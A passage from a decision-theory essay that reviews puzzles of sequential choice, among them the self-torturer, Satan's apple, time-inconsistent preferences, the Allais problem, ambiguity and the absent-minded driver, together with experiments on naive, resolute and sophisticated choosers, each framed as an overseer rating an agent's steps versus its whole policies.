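The self-torturer has two such projects, making enough money and living fairly free of pain. He would fail at the first if he refused every offer and at the second if he accepted them all. He can rationally stop at any point that achieves both to an acceptable degree. Barry's case is different because his injection is not part of a series, so avoiding pain does not permit him to refuse the money.

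Some critics think this account makes too much of vagueness. Richard Chappell, in *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), finds it strange for an author to aim at a vague level of sufficiency, and considers our interest in avoiding pain graded rather than vague. If each hour of work makes the book slightly better, the author can weigh that improvement against the pleasure of reading the newspaper, as in any ordinary choice. Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, suspects that the puzzle is a form of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap. If so, it gives no special reason to revise the theory of rational choice. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds both the planning solution and Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution incomplete.

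Their account shows what an overseer of single actions would miss, whether or not it succeeds as a theory of rationality. The overseer would be right to let the agent read the newspaper on any one afternoon, but an agent given that permission each afternoon could read the newspaper every afternoon. As with the reports to the two offices, a list of the actions permitted in each context does not specify which policies are acceptable.

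One remedy is to set a minimum amount of work. Suppose the overseer requires 200 days of work out of the next 300. The agent can then take any day off until it has taken 100, after which it must work every remaining day. This makes the project like buying milk, and an overseer who knows how many days off the agent has taken can rate each day correctly. But the sharp cutoff does not match the overseer's own judgment, since 199 days would probably have been enough too.

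### Satan's Apple

Even an overseer with coherent preferences and perfectly accurate ratings can approve steps that add up to a bad result if the number of choices is infinite. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden. Her first priority is to stay, and her second is to eat as much apple as possible.

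Satan advises Eve to consider one piece at a time. If she takes only finitely many other pieces, one more gives her extra apple and carries no penalty. If she takes infinitely many others, God will expel her from the Garden anyway, and this piece still gives her more apple. Either way, she is better off taking it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and God expels her.

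Eve's preferences are sound, because every plan has a definite value and she ranks them all consistently. Suppose the pieces are a half, a quarter, an eighth of the apple and so on, the whole apple is worth 1, and staying in the Garden is worth 10. Then taking nothing is worth 10, taking only the first three pieces is worth 10.875, and taking every piece is worth 1, because she loses the Garden.

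Correcting the plan one step at a time would not help Eve. If she is going to take every piece, refusing just one gains her nothing and loses her that piece. No change to a single choice improves the plan, so policy iteration would stop there, even though taking nothing would be worth 9 more. This could not happen in a finite problem.

If Eve has to decide on all the pieces at once, Satan's argument fails. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that with infinitely many options, it can be rational to reject an action even if taking it would be better whatever else one does. Eve should take some large finite number of pieces. One more piece would always be better, so although many of her options are very good, none is best, and she has no globally endorsed policy either.

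If she decides about the pieces one after another, faster and faster so that she finishes within an hour, what she should do depends on whether she can bind herself. If she can commit irrevocably to taking the first million pieces and no more, she should make some commitment of that kind. Intending to stop at a million is not enough, because when the time comes she will have the same reason to take the next piece. If she can't bind herself and is sure that taking one piece will not affect what she does later, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece.

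They defend this conclusion by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and wants only what is best for Eve. None of them can influence the others, so each should recommend taking the piece. They think Eve loses the Garden because she can't bind herself, not because her reasoning is at fault. Meacham (2010) rejects this defence in *Binding and Its Consequences*. He argues that the principle behind it, which excuses a decision rule if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves, has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory.

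Bartha, Barker and Hájek show in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* that someone could run a money pump on agents in Eve's position, even though the agents' preferences have no obvious defect. This makes it harder to infer that preferences are irrational because they can be money-pumped. Gustafsson argues that agents who maximize expected utility can avoid exploitation even in an infinite series of offers if they use foresight. It is less clear how foresight would help Eve, because she has no last piece to reason backward from.

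Real agents make only finitely many choices, so there can again be a single step that does the damage. If Satan cut the apple into a million pieces and God expelled Eve for taking more than half, piece 500,001 would trigger the expulsion. An overseer who kept count would object to that piece, but one who looked at each piece alone would approve it like all the others.

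## Judgments that change between planning and acting

An overseer's judgment of a choice can depend on when the agent asks for it. The overseer may approve a plan on Monday and object to carrying it out on Friday, even though nothing unexpected happened in between. An agent that follows such an overseer has to decide which judgment to act on.

### Impatience

Suppose an overseer values a reward at its size divided by (1 + the delay in days). The agent can collect either a reward of 50 on day 10 or a reward of 100 on day 12.

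| Day of judgment | Value of 50 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 12 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 100 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 100 |
| 9 | 25 | 25 | Neither |
| 10 | 50 | 33 | 50 |

On day 0, waiting for the larger reward raises the divisor only from 11 to 13, so the overseer prefers to wait for twice as much. On day 10, waiting raises the divisor from 1 to 3, which outweighs the doubling. The overseer therefore switches to preferring the smaller reward after day 9, despite having learned nothing new.

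An impatient overseer would never switch if it multiplied a reward's value by γ for each day of delay, because the 100 would always be worth 2γ² times as much as the 50. With γ = 0.9, that is 1.62 times as much. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites psychological research suggesting that people and other animals often do switch as the smaller reward gets close. Its example is someone who always plans to save for retirement but, whenever a chance to save comes up, prefers to spend the money on one more trivial indulgence.

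The conflict remains whether the overseer compares whole policies or judges the single step. On day 0 the overseer ranks "wait for the 100" first and would also tell the agent to wait when day 10 comes. On day 10 the same overseer ranks "take the 50" first. Local and global endorsement agree on each date, but both change between day 0 and day 10. A designer who wants either kind of endorsement therefore has to specify when the overseer gives it.

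The later judgment deserves more weight if the overseer has since learned something, such as that an urgent bill is due. To check whether that is why the judgment changed, the agent could ask on day 10 about a choice between 50 on day 20 and 100 on day 22. By the formula above, the overseer again prefers to wait. This suggests the overseer still thinks waiting is generally worthwhile and wants the 50 only because it is available now, which favours the day 0 judgment. Still, an agent that waits is refusing what its overseer wants then. In *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Panaccione (2009) ask, "Who is to say which are the true preferences of the individual?"

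Judgments can also change once an event is over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a patient wakes up in hospital with no memory of the day before. The patient either had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have nine hours of it tomorrow. Most people would hope for the ten hours, because the surgery would already be over. But someone booking the surgery a month ahead would surely choose the nine hours. An overseer who rates the booking on the morning between the two dates may therefore disapprove of a choice he approved beforehand and would approve again a year later.

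### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

In 1956, the economist Robert Strotz studied changes of mind like these in a consumer who plans future spending. As Lotito recounts, Hammond later extended the analysis beyond consumption, with the example of a man considering an addictive drug. The man would most like to take it for a while and stop before it harms him. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become addicted. But he knows that once he has started, he will prefer to carry on.

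A naive chooser ignores the coming change. He starts the drug, intending to stop, and becomes an addict.

A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will want later and rules out any plan he would abandon. Strotz called this consistent planning. For example, if the chooser predicts that he would not stop taking an addictive drug once he started, his real options are addiction and never starting, so he never starts.

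A resolute chooser, whom McClennen added to the list, adopts the plan that looks best at the start and keeps to it. He takes the drug and then stops, although by then he would rather continue. The example makes resolute choice look easier than it may be, since an addict may be unable to stop as he resolved to.

A naive agent plans to wait but takes the 50 on day 10. A resolute agent waits and collects 100. A sophisticated agent realizes on day 0 that it will take the 50, and it looks for a way to prevent this. Suppose a bank offers to lock in the later reward for a fee. The sophisticated agent would pay 40 of the 100, because on day 0 the remaining 60 on day 12 is worth 4.62 to the overseer, while 50 on day 10 is worth 4.55.

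These choosers correspond to different ways of following an overseer. An agent that acts on each rating as it comes is naive if the overseer assumes that today's plan will hold, and sophisticated if the overseer rates each step by considering how they will actually rate the later ones. An agent that follows the policy the overseer ranked highest at the start, whatever the overseer thinks later, is resolute.

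### The Allais problem as a tree

Raiffa's urn, which holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, produces a similar conflict without any impatience. Suppose an orange ball pays nothing. After a white ball, the agent can take a sure $1 million or a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Before the draw, there are two plans:

- "Take the million if white" gives an 11% chance of $1 million.
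- "Gamble if white" gives a 0.11 × 10/11 = 10% chance of $5 million.

Most people prefer the 10% chance of $5 million, since the odds are nearly the same and the prize is much bigger. But suppose after a white ball, the overseer would rather have the sure million than risk ending up with nothing. An agent that follows this later rating carries out the plan the overseer had ranked lower, an 11% chance of $1 million.

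This combination violates independence, so expected utility theory rules it out. Rank-dependent expected utility, a popular alternative theory, allows it. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and replaces their probabilities with weights. For a gamble with a single prize, the value is w(p) × u(prize), and Hey and Panaccione use the weighting formula

w(p) = pᵍ / (pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ)^(1/g)

When g is 1, the weight equals the probability and the theory reduces to expected utility. When g is 0.6, small chances of winning get more weight than their probability, and large chances get less. Suppose u($1 million) is 1 and u($5 million) is 1.2.

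| When the overseer judges | Gambling for $5 million | Taking $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 0.188 × 1.2 = 0.226 | 0.197 × 1 = 0.197 |
| After a white ball | 0.715 × 1.2 = 0.858 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

Before the draw, the weights of the two chances are almost equal, so the option with the larger prize ranks higher. After a white ball is drawn, giving up certainty lowers the weight from 1 to 0.715, and the extra utility of $5 million doesn't make up for that reduction.

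Unlike the impatient overseer, this one gives the same answer to the same question on every occasion. Even after a white ball, he thinks a 10% chance of $5 million is better than an 11% chance of $1 million. If the agent asks him before the draw to choose between a sure million and the gamble, he already prefers the million. Collecting all the ratings on day 0 would have resolved the impatient overseer's conflict, but it does not help here, because this overseer's rating of a step conflicts with his ranking of plans.

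A naive agent plans to gamble and then takes the million. A resolute agent gambles as planned. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will take the million and, if it cannot commit to gambling, accepts that the draw is worth only an 11% chance of $1 million.

### What foresight can cost

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, a 2018 philosophy paper, gives the preferences above to a sophisticated chooser called Frieda and offers her a way to commit herself, at an unspecified price. Suppose she can pay $1,000 before the draw to guarantee that she will gamble after a white ball. She knows that otherwise she will take the million, and she prefers the 10% chance of $5 million strongly enough to pay.

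If Frieda had declined to pay and then gambled after a white ball, she would have faced the same draw and the same gamble but ended up with $1,000 more, whichever ball came up and whether or not the gamble succeeded.

Naive choice can be just as wasteful. Lotito describes a decision tree of McClennen's, based on choices that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied. The chooser prefers a sure $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. At the start she can enter a draw that gives her a 34% chance of reaching the choice between the sure $2,400 and the gamble on $2,500. She can instead accept a side offer of $1 for certain plus a 34% chance of $2,400.

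The naive chooser turns down the side offer because she plans to gamble. If she reaches the choice, she takes the $2,400 instead, so she ends up with what the side offer would have given her, minus the dollar. The sophisticated chooser predicts that she would do the same, so she accepts the side offer. The resolute chooser turns it down and gambles if she reaches the choice, which gives her the 33% chance of $2,500 that all three preferred at the start.

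In McClennen's terms, each chooser gives up a different one of the conditions under which choosing step by step agrees with choosing a whole plan. The naive chooser gives up dynamic consistency, and the resolute chooser gives up separability. The sophisticated chooser keeps both but no longer treats a plan carried out in steps as equivalent to the same plan fixed by a single choice, so she will pay to fix the plan in advance.

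The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld defends choosers like Frieda. He argues that the plan to decline to pay and then gamble was never available to her, because she would have taken the million. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* replies that the plan was unavailable only because she insists on following her later preference, and that this policy needs its own defence.

Whether it has one depends on what Frieda's aims are. If her preferences between gambles are aims in their own right, she does nothing wrong by taking the million, since she prefers it to the only other option still open. But on this view it is hard to call any choice under risk irrational. Someone with a strong enough desire for certainty could rationally pick a sure result that is worse than every possible outcome of the gamble.

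If only outcomes matter to Frieda, which here means money, then paying the $1,000 is a clear mistake. But wanting money doesn't determine how much risk she should take to get it. The paper's example is the Cookie Monster, who cares only about cookies and can trade 40 of them for a coin toss that could win him 100. Either accepting or refusing seems reasonable. Likewise, Frieda may reasonably choose either option after a white ball. She can avoid the loss by resolving to gamble, or by keeping her $1,000 and taking the million, and neither requires her to become an expected-utility maximizer.

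This defence of resolute choice is weaker for the impatient overseer. Frieda always prefers more money to less, so gambling does not conflict with her view of the outcomes. On day 10, the impatient overseer thinks 100 in two days is worse than 50 now, so keeping to the plan means choosing the outcome he then considers worse. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* suggests that acting this way is irrational in itself.

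Frieda had to pay to commit herself to the gamble. An overseer with an agent can make the same commitment for free by telling the agent before the draw to gamble, provided the agent keeps to this instruction. The drawback is that the agent must then ignore him when he sees the white ball and asks for the million.

### Machina's reply

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, denies that people like Frieda have to change their minds. In his view, the argument against them assumes that they treat the rest of the tree as a new problem once a white ball has come up. But someone who rejects expected utility cares about how the parts of a gamble fit together. For such a person, a risk that did not materialize is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" but still relevant.

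On Machina's account, Frieda should go on using her original ranking after the draw and put the whole gamble into it, including the part that is over. She therefore does not compare a sure million with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. She compares these two:

- an 89% chance of nothing, already borne, together with an 11% chance of $1 million;
- an 89% chance of nothing, already borne, together with a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

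This is the comparison she made before the draw, so she reaches the same answer and gambles. With the weights used earlier, she compares 0.226 with 0.197 both times and never compares 0.858 with 1. The procedure works for any ranking of gambles, because the later comparison always repeats the earlier one.

Lotito regards this as substantially equivalent to resolute choice, since it leads to the same actions. But McClennen's resolute chooser gambles despite preferring the million at the last step, whereas Machina's chooser has no such conflict because her preference at that step is already about the whole gamble.

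Machina restores agreement by giving up separability, and the usual objection is that possibilities that did not happen should not affect what to do now. Suppose an orange ball would have paid $1 million instead of nothing. "Take the million if white" then guarantees $1 million, while "gamble if white" leaves a 1% chance of nothing, and most people prefer the certain million. Machina's chooser therefore takes the million after a white ball if orange would have paid a million, and gambles if orange would have paid nothing. Two people with the same options and odds could thus choose differently because of a prize that neither can still win.

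Machina's word "consumed" suggests that a past risk can still matter, just as lunch still affects how much dinner you want. The comparison is weak, because lunch leaves you less hungry, whereas an orange ball that nobody drew need not leave any trace. If Frieda forgot what orange would have paid, she would be unable to choose, even though she would know everything about what could still happen to her. It is also unclear how far back she should go. She ran plenty of risks before she came to the urn, and the choice Machina's procedure recommends depends on which of them she counts.

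In other cases, the past clearly does matter. An overseer who tosses a coin to decide which patient gets the last dose of medicine has good reason not to toss it again, because both patients have already had their chance. A rule that past possibilities never matter therefore seems too strong, but the case for counting them is much stronger when they affect what someone is owed than when they affect only how a gamble is evaluated.

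To apply Machina's procedure to an overseer, a designer would have to make the agent describe the whole draw, including the 89% chance of nothing, and ask which complete gamble the overseer prefers. If the agent just says that a white ball has come up and asks whether the overseer wants the million or the gamble, the overseer will choose the million.

### When the probabilities are unknown

So far the overseer has known the odds. Economists call it ambiguity when the odds are unknown, and many people dislike it. *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2010) shows that this dislike can produce the same conflict.

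An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are amber, and the other 60 are blue or green in an unknown proportion. The overseer judges each plan by its expected payoff under the least favourable proportion. The agent can take a safe option, which pays ½ if the drawn ball is amber or blue and 1 if it is green, or it can wait to hear whether the ball is green. If the ball is green, the agent gets 1. If not, the agent bets on amber or blue and gets 1 for a correct bet.

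| Plan | Least favourable proportion | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then bet on blue | Makes no difference | 2/3 |
| Take the safe option | No green balls | 1/2 |
| Wait, then bet on amber | No green balls | 1/3 |

At the start, the best plan is to wait and then bet on blue. This plan pays if the ball drawn is blue or green, and exactly 60 balls are one of those two colors, however many there are of each.

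Suppose the agent then learns that the ball is not green. The chance that it is amber lies between 1/3, if all 60 uncertain balls are blue, and 1, if none are. The chance that it is blue lies between 0 and 2/3. The cautious overseer compares the lowest chances, 1/3 and 0, and tells the agent to bet on amber. Before green was ruled out, green balls protected the bet on blue by making up for any shortage of blue ones.

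A naive agent waits and then bets on amber, the worst of the three plans. A resolute agent waits and bets on blue. A sophisticated agent knows that waiting would lead to a bet on amber, worth 1/3, so it takes the safe option, worth 1/2.

Sophistication is hard to identify because nobody can observe what a person expects to choose later. Economists have often treated consistent planning as a game between several selves, one for each time the person chooses. Lotito describes a model of this kind by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, in which each point in the decision tree has its own agent and the solution is an equilibrium among them. Siniscalchi instead gives an account of a single person, based on how that person ranks whole decision trees at the start.

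In the urn example, imagine three versions of waiting, in which the agent will be able to bet on either colour, only on amber, or only on blue. The sophisticated overseer ranks the blue-only version above the amber-only version, which shows that he would like a bet on blue. But he is indifferent between the amber-only version and the one with a free choice, so he must expect not to use the freedom to bet on blue. Siniscalchi defines sophistication by patterns of this sort and proves that, with some further assumptions, they imply consistent planning. One of those assumptions is that if several options will look equally good later, the person follows the one that looks best from the earlier standpoint.

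This explains why a sophisticated chooser may turn down free information, which critics consider paradoxical. Suppose the agent could place the bet on blue before hearing anything, with green still paying 1. This bet is worth 2/3. Hearing first whether the ball is green lowers the value to 1/3, because the overseer will then switch to amber. The overseer turns down the information to avoid that later choice, so he could hear it without any loss if the bet on blue were binding.

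A designer could use the same method by asking an overseer to rank ways of being consulted, such as "ask me again after the draw" and "settle it now". The ranking would show whether the overseer expects his own later ratings to spoil the plan.

### Experiments on how people choose

Hey and Lotito (2009), in *Naive, resolute or sophisticated?*, tried to find out which kind of chooser people are. They gave 12 decision trees, in three sets of four, to 50 students at the University of York. In one tree, which resembled McClennen's, participants could either enter a draw with a 25% chance of reaching a choice between a sure £30 and an 80% chance of £50, or take a 25% chance of £30 with £1 added.

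A participant with the right preferences would reveal their type through their choices in this tree. A naive participant enters the draw and then takes the £30, a resolute one enters and gambles, and a sophisticated one takes the offer with the extra pound. But Hey and Lotito note that participants who face the same question twice give different answers about 25% to 35% of the time, so a single choice is weak evidence of someone's type.

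Hey and Lotito therefore also had participants bid for the right to play each tree, in groups of five. The highest bidder for one randomly chosen tree paid the second-highest bid and received the winnings. Bids carry extra information because a naive participant values a tree as if they will carry out their plan, while a sophisticated one allows for the change of mind. Using each participant's 12 choices and 12 bids, they fitted a rank-dependent model with random errors for each type and assigned the participant to the type that made their answers most probable. Most participants were naive or resolute, slightly more of them naive, and very few were sophisticated.

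Hey and Panaccione used a simpler task with 71 participants in Rome, mostly students. In each of 27 problems, a participant divided €40 between left and right. The computer then picked a side at random, using probabilities the participant knew, and the participant divided the money on that side between two further options. A second random pick decided which of the two amounts was the payoff. At the end, each participant received the payoff from one problem.

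Hey and Panaccione added a fourth type, the myopic chooser, who treats the present stage as if it were the last. Other writers, including Lotito, use "myopic" to mean naive. To show how the types differ, Hey and Panaccione calculated what each would do with the same moderately risk-averse preferences and g = 0.6. In one problem, left has a 60% chance at the first stage and, after that, an 80% chance at the second.

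| Type | Euros on left at the first stage | Euros on left at the second stage, after left comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 20.00 | 13.80 |
| Naive | 28.88 | 19.93 |
| Resolute | 28.88 | 23.32 |
| Sophisticated | 24.69 | 17.04 |

The naive and resolute choosers start with the same plan, but only the resolute one carries it out.

Hey and Panaccione estimated each participant's risk aversion, weighting parameter g and precision of choice, and then picked the best-fitting type. The resolute type fitted best for 39 people (55%), the sophisticated type for 16 (23%), the naive type for 9 and the myopic type for 7. The high number of resolute participants surprised Hey and Panaccione because the software presented the problem one stage at a time and, if anything, discouraged planning ahead.

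Many of these classifications are uncertain. For 35 of the 71 participants, no type fitted significantly better than all the others at the 5% level. Among the remaining 36, 61% were resolute. In simulations with one typical set of preferences, the method always identified naive and resolute choosers correctly but misclassified myopic ones 30% of the time. Only 35 participants had a weighting parameter significantly different from 1. The others may have been maximizing expected utility, in which case all the types except the myopic one would behave alike and the conflict would not arise. Among the 35 whose parameter did differ significantly, 24 were resolute and 7 sophisticated.

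In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues later ran the same task without stating the odds. Students in Bari had to guess them from boxes of moving squares in two colours. Of 58 students who played for money, 57% fitted expected utility best, 36% were resolute, 5% myopic and 2% sophisticated. Among another 58 playing for hypothetical money, the shares were 67%, 24%, 9% and zero. The small share of sophisticated choosers is not very informative, because for most participants the sophisticated model fitted almost exactly as well as expected utility, and the comparison penalized it for having two more parameters.

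The experiments give a designer little reason to assume that an overseer is sophisticated, although economic models usually assume sophistication. It is much less clear whether to expect naive or resolute overseers, because Hey and Lotito found slightly more naive participants than resolute ones, while Hey and Panaccione found several times as many resolute participants as naive ones. The difference may come from the task, since dividing a sum of money between branches could encourage people to think about the whole problem more than choosing a branch does.

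The participants were also choosing for themselves, for modest sums, with less than about a minute between planning and acting. That is too short a delay to produce the impatience of the overseer who wanted his 50 on day 10. None of the participants rated an agent's actions or saw an agent refuse a request. A person who sticks to their own plan might still object to an agent that makes them stick to it.

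However, a naive overseer who rated each step of Hey and Lotito's tree separately would approve of passing up the extra pound, because he expects to gamble later. He would then approve of taking the sure £30. An agent that followed both ratings would leave him a pound worse off than if he had accepted the extra pound, whether or not he reached the second choice.

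## Decisions that affect one another through memory, prediction or coordination

An overseer can have fixed preferences, maximize expected utility and update beliefs correctly, and still endorse steps that make up a poor policy. The proof that good steps make a good policy assumes that the agent can change what it does at one point while everything else stays the same. A forgetful agent can't do this, because it has to act the same way at points it can't tell apart, and an agent whose behaviour somebody predicts can't do it either. When two choices work only if they match, the agent can change one alone, but this may only make things worse.

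### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his midnight drive home. The first exit on the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he misses both, he has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and at the second he won't remember whether he has passed the first. He therefore faces the same context at both exits, and his policy has to give the same instruction at each.

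If he can't randomize, he can either always leave the highway, for a payoff of 0, or always continue, for a payoff of 1, so he plans to continue. When he reaches an exit, he knows that his plan takes him past both, so he thinks this one is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving would then be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, so he wants to leave. But if he would leave at any exit he reaches, this must be the first one, where leaving is worth 0.

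He does better by randomizing. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so the policy is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomizing helps only because he can meet the same context twice in one drive. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following a 1957 result by John Isbell, that in problems where this can't happen, some policy that doesn't randomize does at least as well as any that does.

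### What the driver thinks at an exit

Suppose he plans to continue with probability 2/3 and then reaches an exit. In three drives he would on average pass the first exit three times and the second twice, so he believes with probability 0.6 that this is the first. He now reconsiders p for the rest of the drive, using one value for both exits:

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

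The second term covers the chance that he is already at the second exit, where continuing brings 1 and leaving brings 4. The sum is highest at p = 1/3, and by this calculation switching from 2/3 raises the value of his position from 1.6 to 1.8. Yet a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every exit averages only 1 per drive, less than the 4/3 he would average under his original plan. Piccione and Rubinstein find that the only plan he would not want to change is to continue with probability 4/9, which averages about 1.19.

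His tastes haven't changed, and he has learned nothing unexpected, since he knew all along that he would reach an exit. The problem is that the calculation holds fixed his 40% chance of being at the second exit. That chance is 40% only because he continues at the first exit with probability 2/3, and if he lowers p at both exits, he is less likely to reach the second.

Letting the belief change with p is not enough to fix this. A commenter on Wei Dai's online post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, calculated that the best p is then about 0.53. The remaining error is that the driver averages his payoff over exits instead of over drives. Every drive that pays anything reaches both exits, so adding up the payoffs exit by exit counts each payoff twice and gives 2(4p − 3p²), which is still highest at p = 2/3. But the average divides that total by the expected number of exits he reaches,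 1 + p, which he can reduce by leaving earlier.

### The reply of Aumann, Hart and Perry

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver reasons differently at the bar and on the road, but deny that this makes him inconsistent. In their view, a driver at one exit can decide only what he does there, not what he does at the other exit, although he knows that the same reasoning will apply at both. A later economic model, *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), adopts this view on the grounds that a forgetful player who deviates from the plan will forget having done so.

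Suppose, then, that the driver will continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, whatever he does now. He compares his two actions:

- Leaving is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon his plan to continue with probability 2/3. Any other probability would give him a reason to change the plan. For example, if he planned to continue with probability 1/3, he would believe with probability 0.75 that this was the first exit. Continuing would then be worth 2.5 and leaving only 1, so he would want to continue for certain.

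Piccione and Rubinstein had described the same test, with help from Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson, and proved that a best plan always passes it when the driver's beliefs match how often he visits each point. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) reaches a similar conclusion through a somewhat different analysis. But the result depends on how the driver forgets. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board constructs variants in which the best plan fails the test because what the driver thinks possible at one point is no longer fully consistent with what he thinks possible at another.

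Piccione and Rubinstein reply to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). They call the view of Aumann and colleagues plausible but see no reason one must accept it. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince a driver that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. They also imagine a driver who runs a program to choose his p and can then replace it with one that uses a different p at every exit from then on. If the program recommends 2/3, the earlier calculation favours replacing it with 1/3. A driver who thinks replacement is possible needs some other reason to keep the program, such as that drivers who keep it have higher average payoffs.

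The driver's estimate of what the trip is worth also shifts. At the bar he would accept 4/3 to call it off, but at an exit he would refuse that offer because he values the trip at 1.6. Joseph Halpern and his co-author Grove pointed this out, and Aumann and colleagues explain such shifts in *The Forgetful Passenger* with a lottery ticket. The ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if a trip ends at a certain place, which happens a quarter of the time. A passenger who buys one ticket at the start loses $5 on average. But a forgetful passenger who buys one at every stop gains $5 per trip on average, because half of his trips go on to a second stop, where a ticket has an even chance of winning. A belief of 0.6 is therefore right for bets settled separately at each exit, but the drive home pays only once.

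An overseer who rates the driver's single actions can fail to reach the best policy even if every rating is accurate. If the overseer expects the driver to follow the best policy, leaving and continuing get equal ratings, so the overseer also endorses a driver who always leaves, which gets 0. If the overseer notices this and rates again, the driver is now certain to be at the first exit. Continuing once is worth 4, because the driver would leave at the next exit, so the driver switches to always continuing, which gets 1. The overseer then rates leaving at 2 and continuing at 1, and the driver goes back to always leaving. Repeated rounds of accurate rating lead an agent with a good memory to the best policy, but they make this driver alternate between always leaving and always continuing.

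### Two choices that have to match

Suppose an agent acts in two contexts and, in each, doesn't know what it does in the other. The overseer gets 10 if the agent picks A in both, 6 if it picks B in both, and 0 otherwise. An overseer who ranks whole policies wants A in both.

An overseer who rates each context separately, and knows that the agent picks B in the other, rates B 6 and A 0. Both choices of B are therefore locally endorsed, and the agent stays at 6. More generally, if q is the probability that the agent picks A in the other context, A is worth 10q and B is worth 6(1 − q). The overseer prefers B when q is below 3/8. When q is exactly 3/8, both actions are worth 3.75. If an agent picks A with probability 3/8 in each context, the overseer therefore endorses everything it does, even though it averages 3.75 and would get 6 by always choosing B.

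*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) has a similar example and notes that such a policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. If matching As were worth a million instead of 10, an overseer certain that the agent picks B elsewhere would still be right to prefer B. But a little doubt would change the rating, because even a one in 100,000 chance that the agent picks A elsewhere would make A the better choice.

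Memory would solve the problem. If the agent knew in the second context what it had done in the first, backward induction would have it match its earlier choice, and it would then pick A at the start. It wouldn't have to remember everything. Piccione and Rubinstein give the example of an officer who can see the enemy and can't describe the position to the officer in charge of the artillery, but can still send word on whether to open fire.

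Ranking whole policies removes the trap at B, but copies of an agent can still fail to match. Suppose B were also worth 10. Then "A in both" and "B in both" would tie for best, and two copies would fail if each followed a different one. *Learning with Linear Function Approximations in Mean-Field Control* (2024) gives a similar example for a very large population of agents. The agents can act independently if the best policy is unique, but otherwise they need to agree on one first.

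### Team theory

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner founded the theory of teams, whose members share a goal but may have different information. The theory also applies to a single agent. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) describes one standard model that assigns every decision to a separate member, even if the same person makes them all and forgets nothing. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) similarly describes a forgetful player as a team whose members act independently on the player's behalf.

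Let W(γ₁, γ₂) be the expected payoff when one member follows rule γ₁ and the other follows rule γ₂. A pair of rules is team-optimal if no other pair has a higher payoff. It is person-by-person optimal if neither member could raise the payoff by changing their own rule while the other's stayed the same:

W(γ₁\*, γ₂\*) ≥ W(γ₁, γ₂\*) for every γ₁, and W(γ₁\*, γ₂\*) ≥ W(γ₁\*, γ₂) for every γ₂

Team optimality corresponds to global endorsement, and person-by-person optimality to local endorsement by an overseer who knows what the agent does everywhere else. A team-optimal pair is always person-by-person optimal, but a person-by-person optimal pair, such as the two Bs, may not be team-optimal.

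In 1962 Radner found conditions under which a person-by-person optimum must be team-optimal. Yüksel and Saldi present a later generalization in terms of costs. In terms of payoffs, it requires that the members' actions be numbers that can vary continuously and that no member's action affect what another member observes. The payoff must also be smooth and concave. Concavity means that a blend of two combinations of actions has a payoff at least as high as the same blend of their payoffs. The result also needs some technical conditions to keep the expectations finite.

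To see why, suppose some pair of rules is not the best, and another pair beats it by d.

1. Move both members a small fraction of the way toward the better pair. Because the payoff is concave, it starts rising at a rate of at least d.
2. Because the payoff is smooth, the effect of a very small joint move is the sum of the effects of the separate moves.
3. That sum is positive, so at least one member's move must raise the payoff by itself. The original pair was therefore not person-by-person optimal.

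For example, suppose two members choose positions x and y, and the payoff is 10 − (x − y)² − (x − 3)². They want to meet, preferably at 3. If both start at 0, the payoff is 1. The first member can raise it to 5.5 by moving alone to 1.5, and the second can then raise it to 7.75 by moving there too. Each can keep improving the payoff this way as both get closer to 3.

Smoothness matters as well as concavity. Suppose two people are lifting a table and the payoff is the height of the lower end. This payoff is concave, but it has a kink where the ends are level. If both ends are at 2 feet, neither person can increase the payoff alone, although they could increase it by lifting together.

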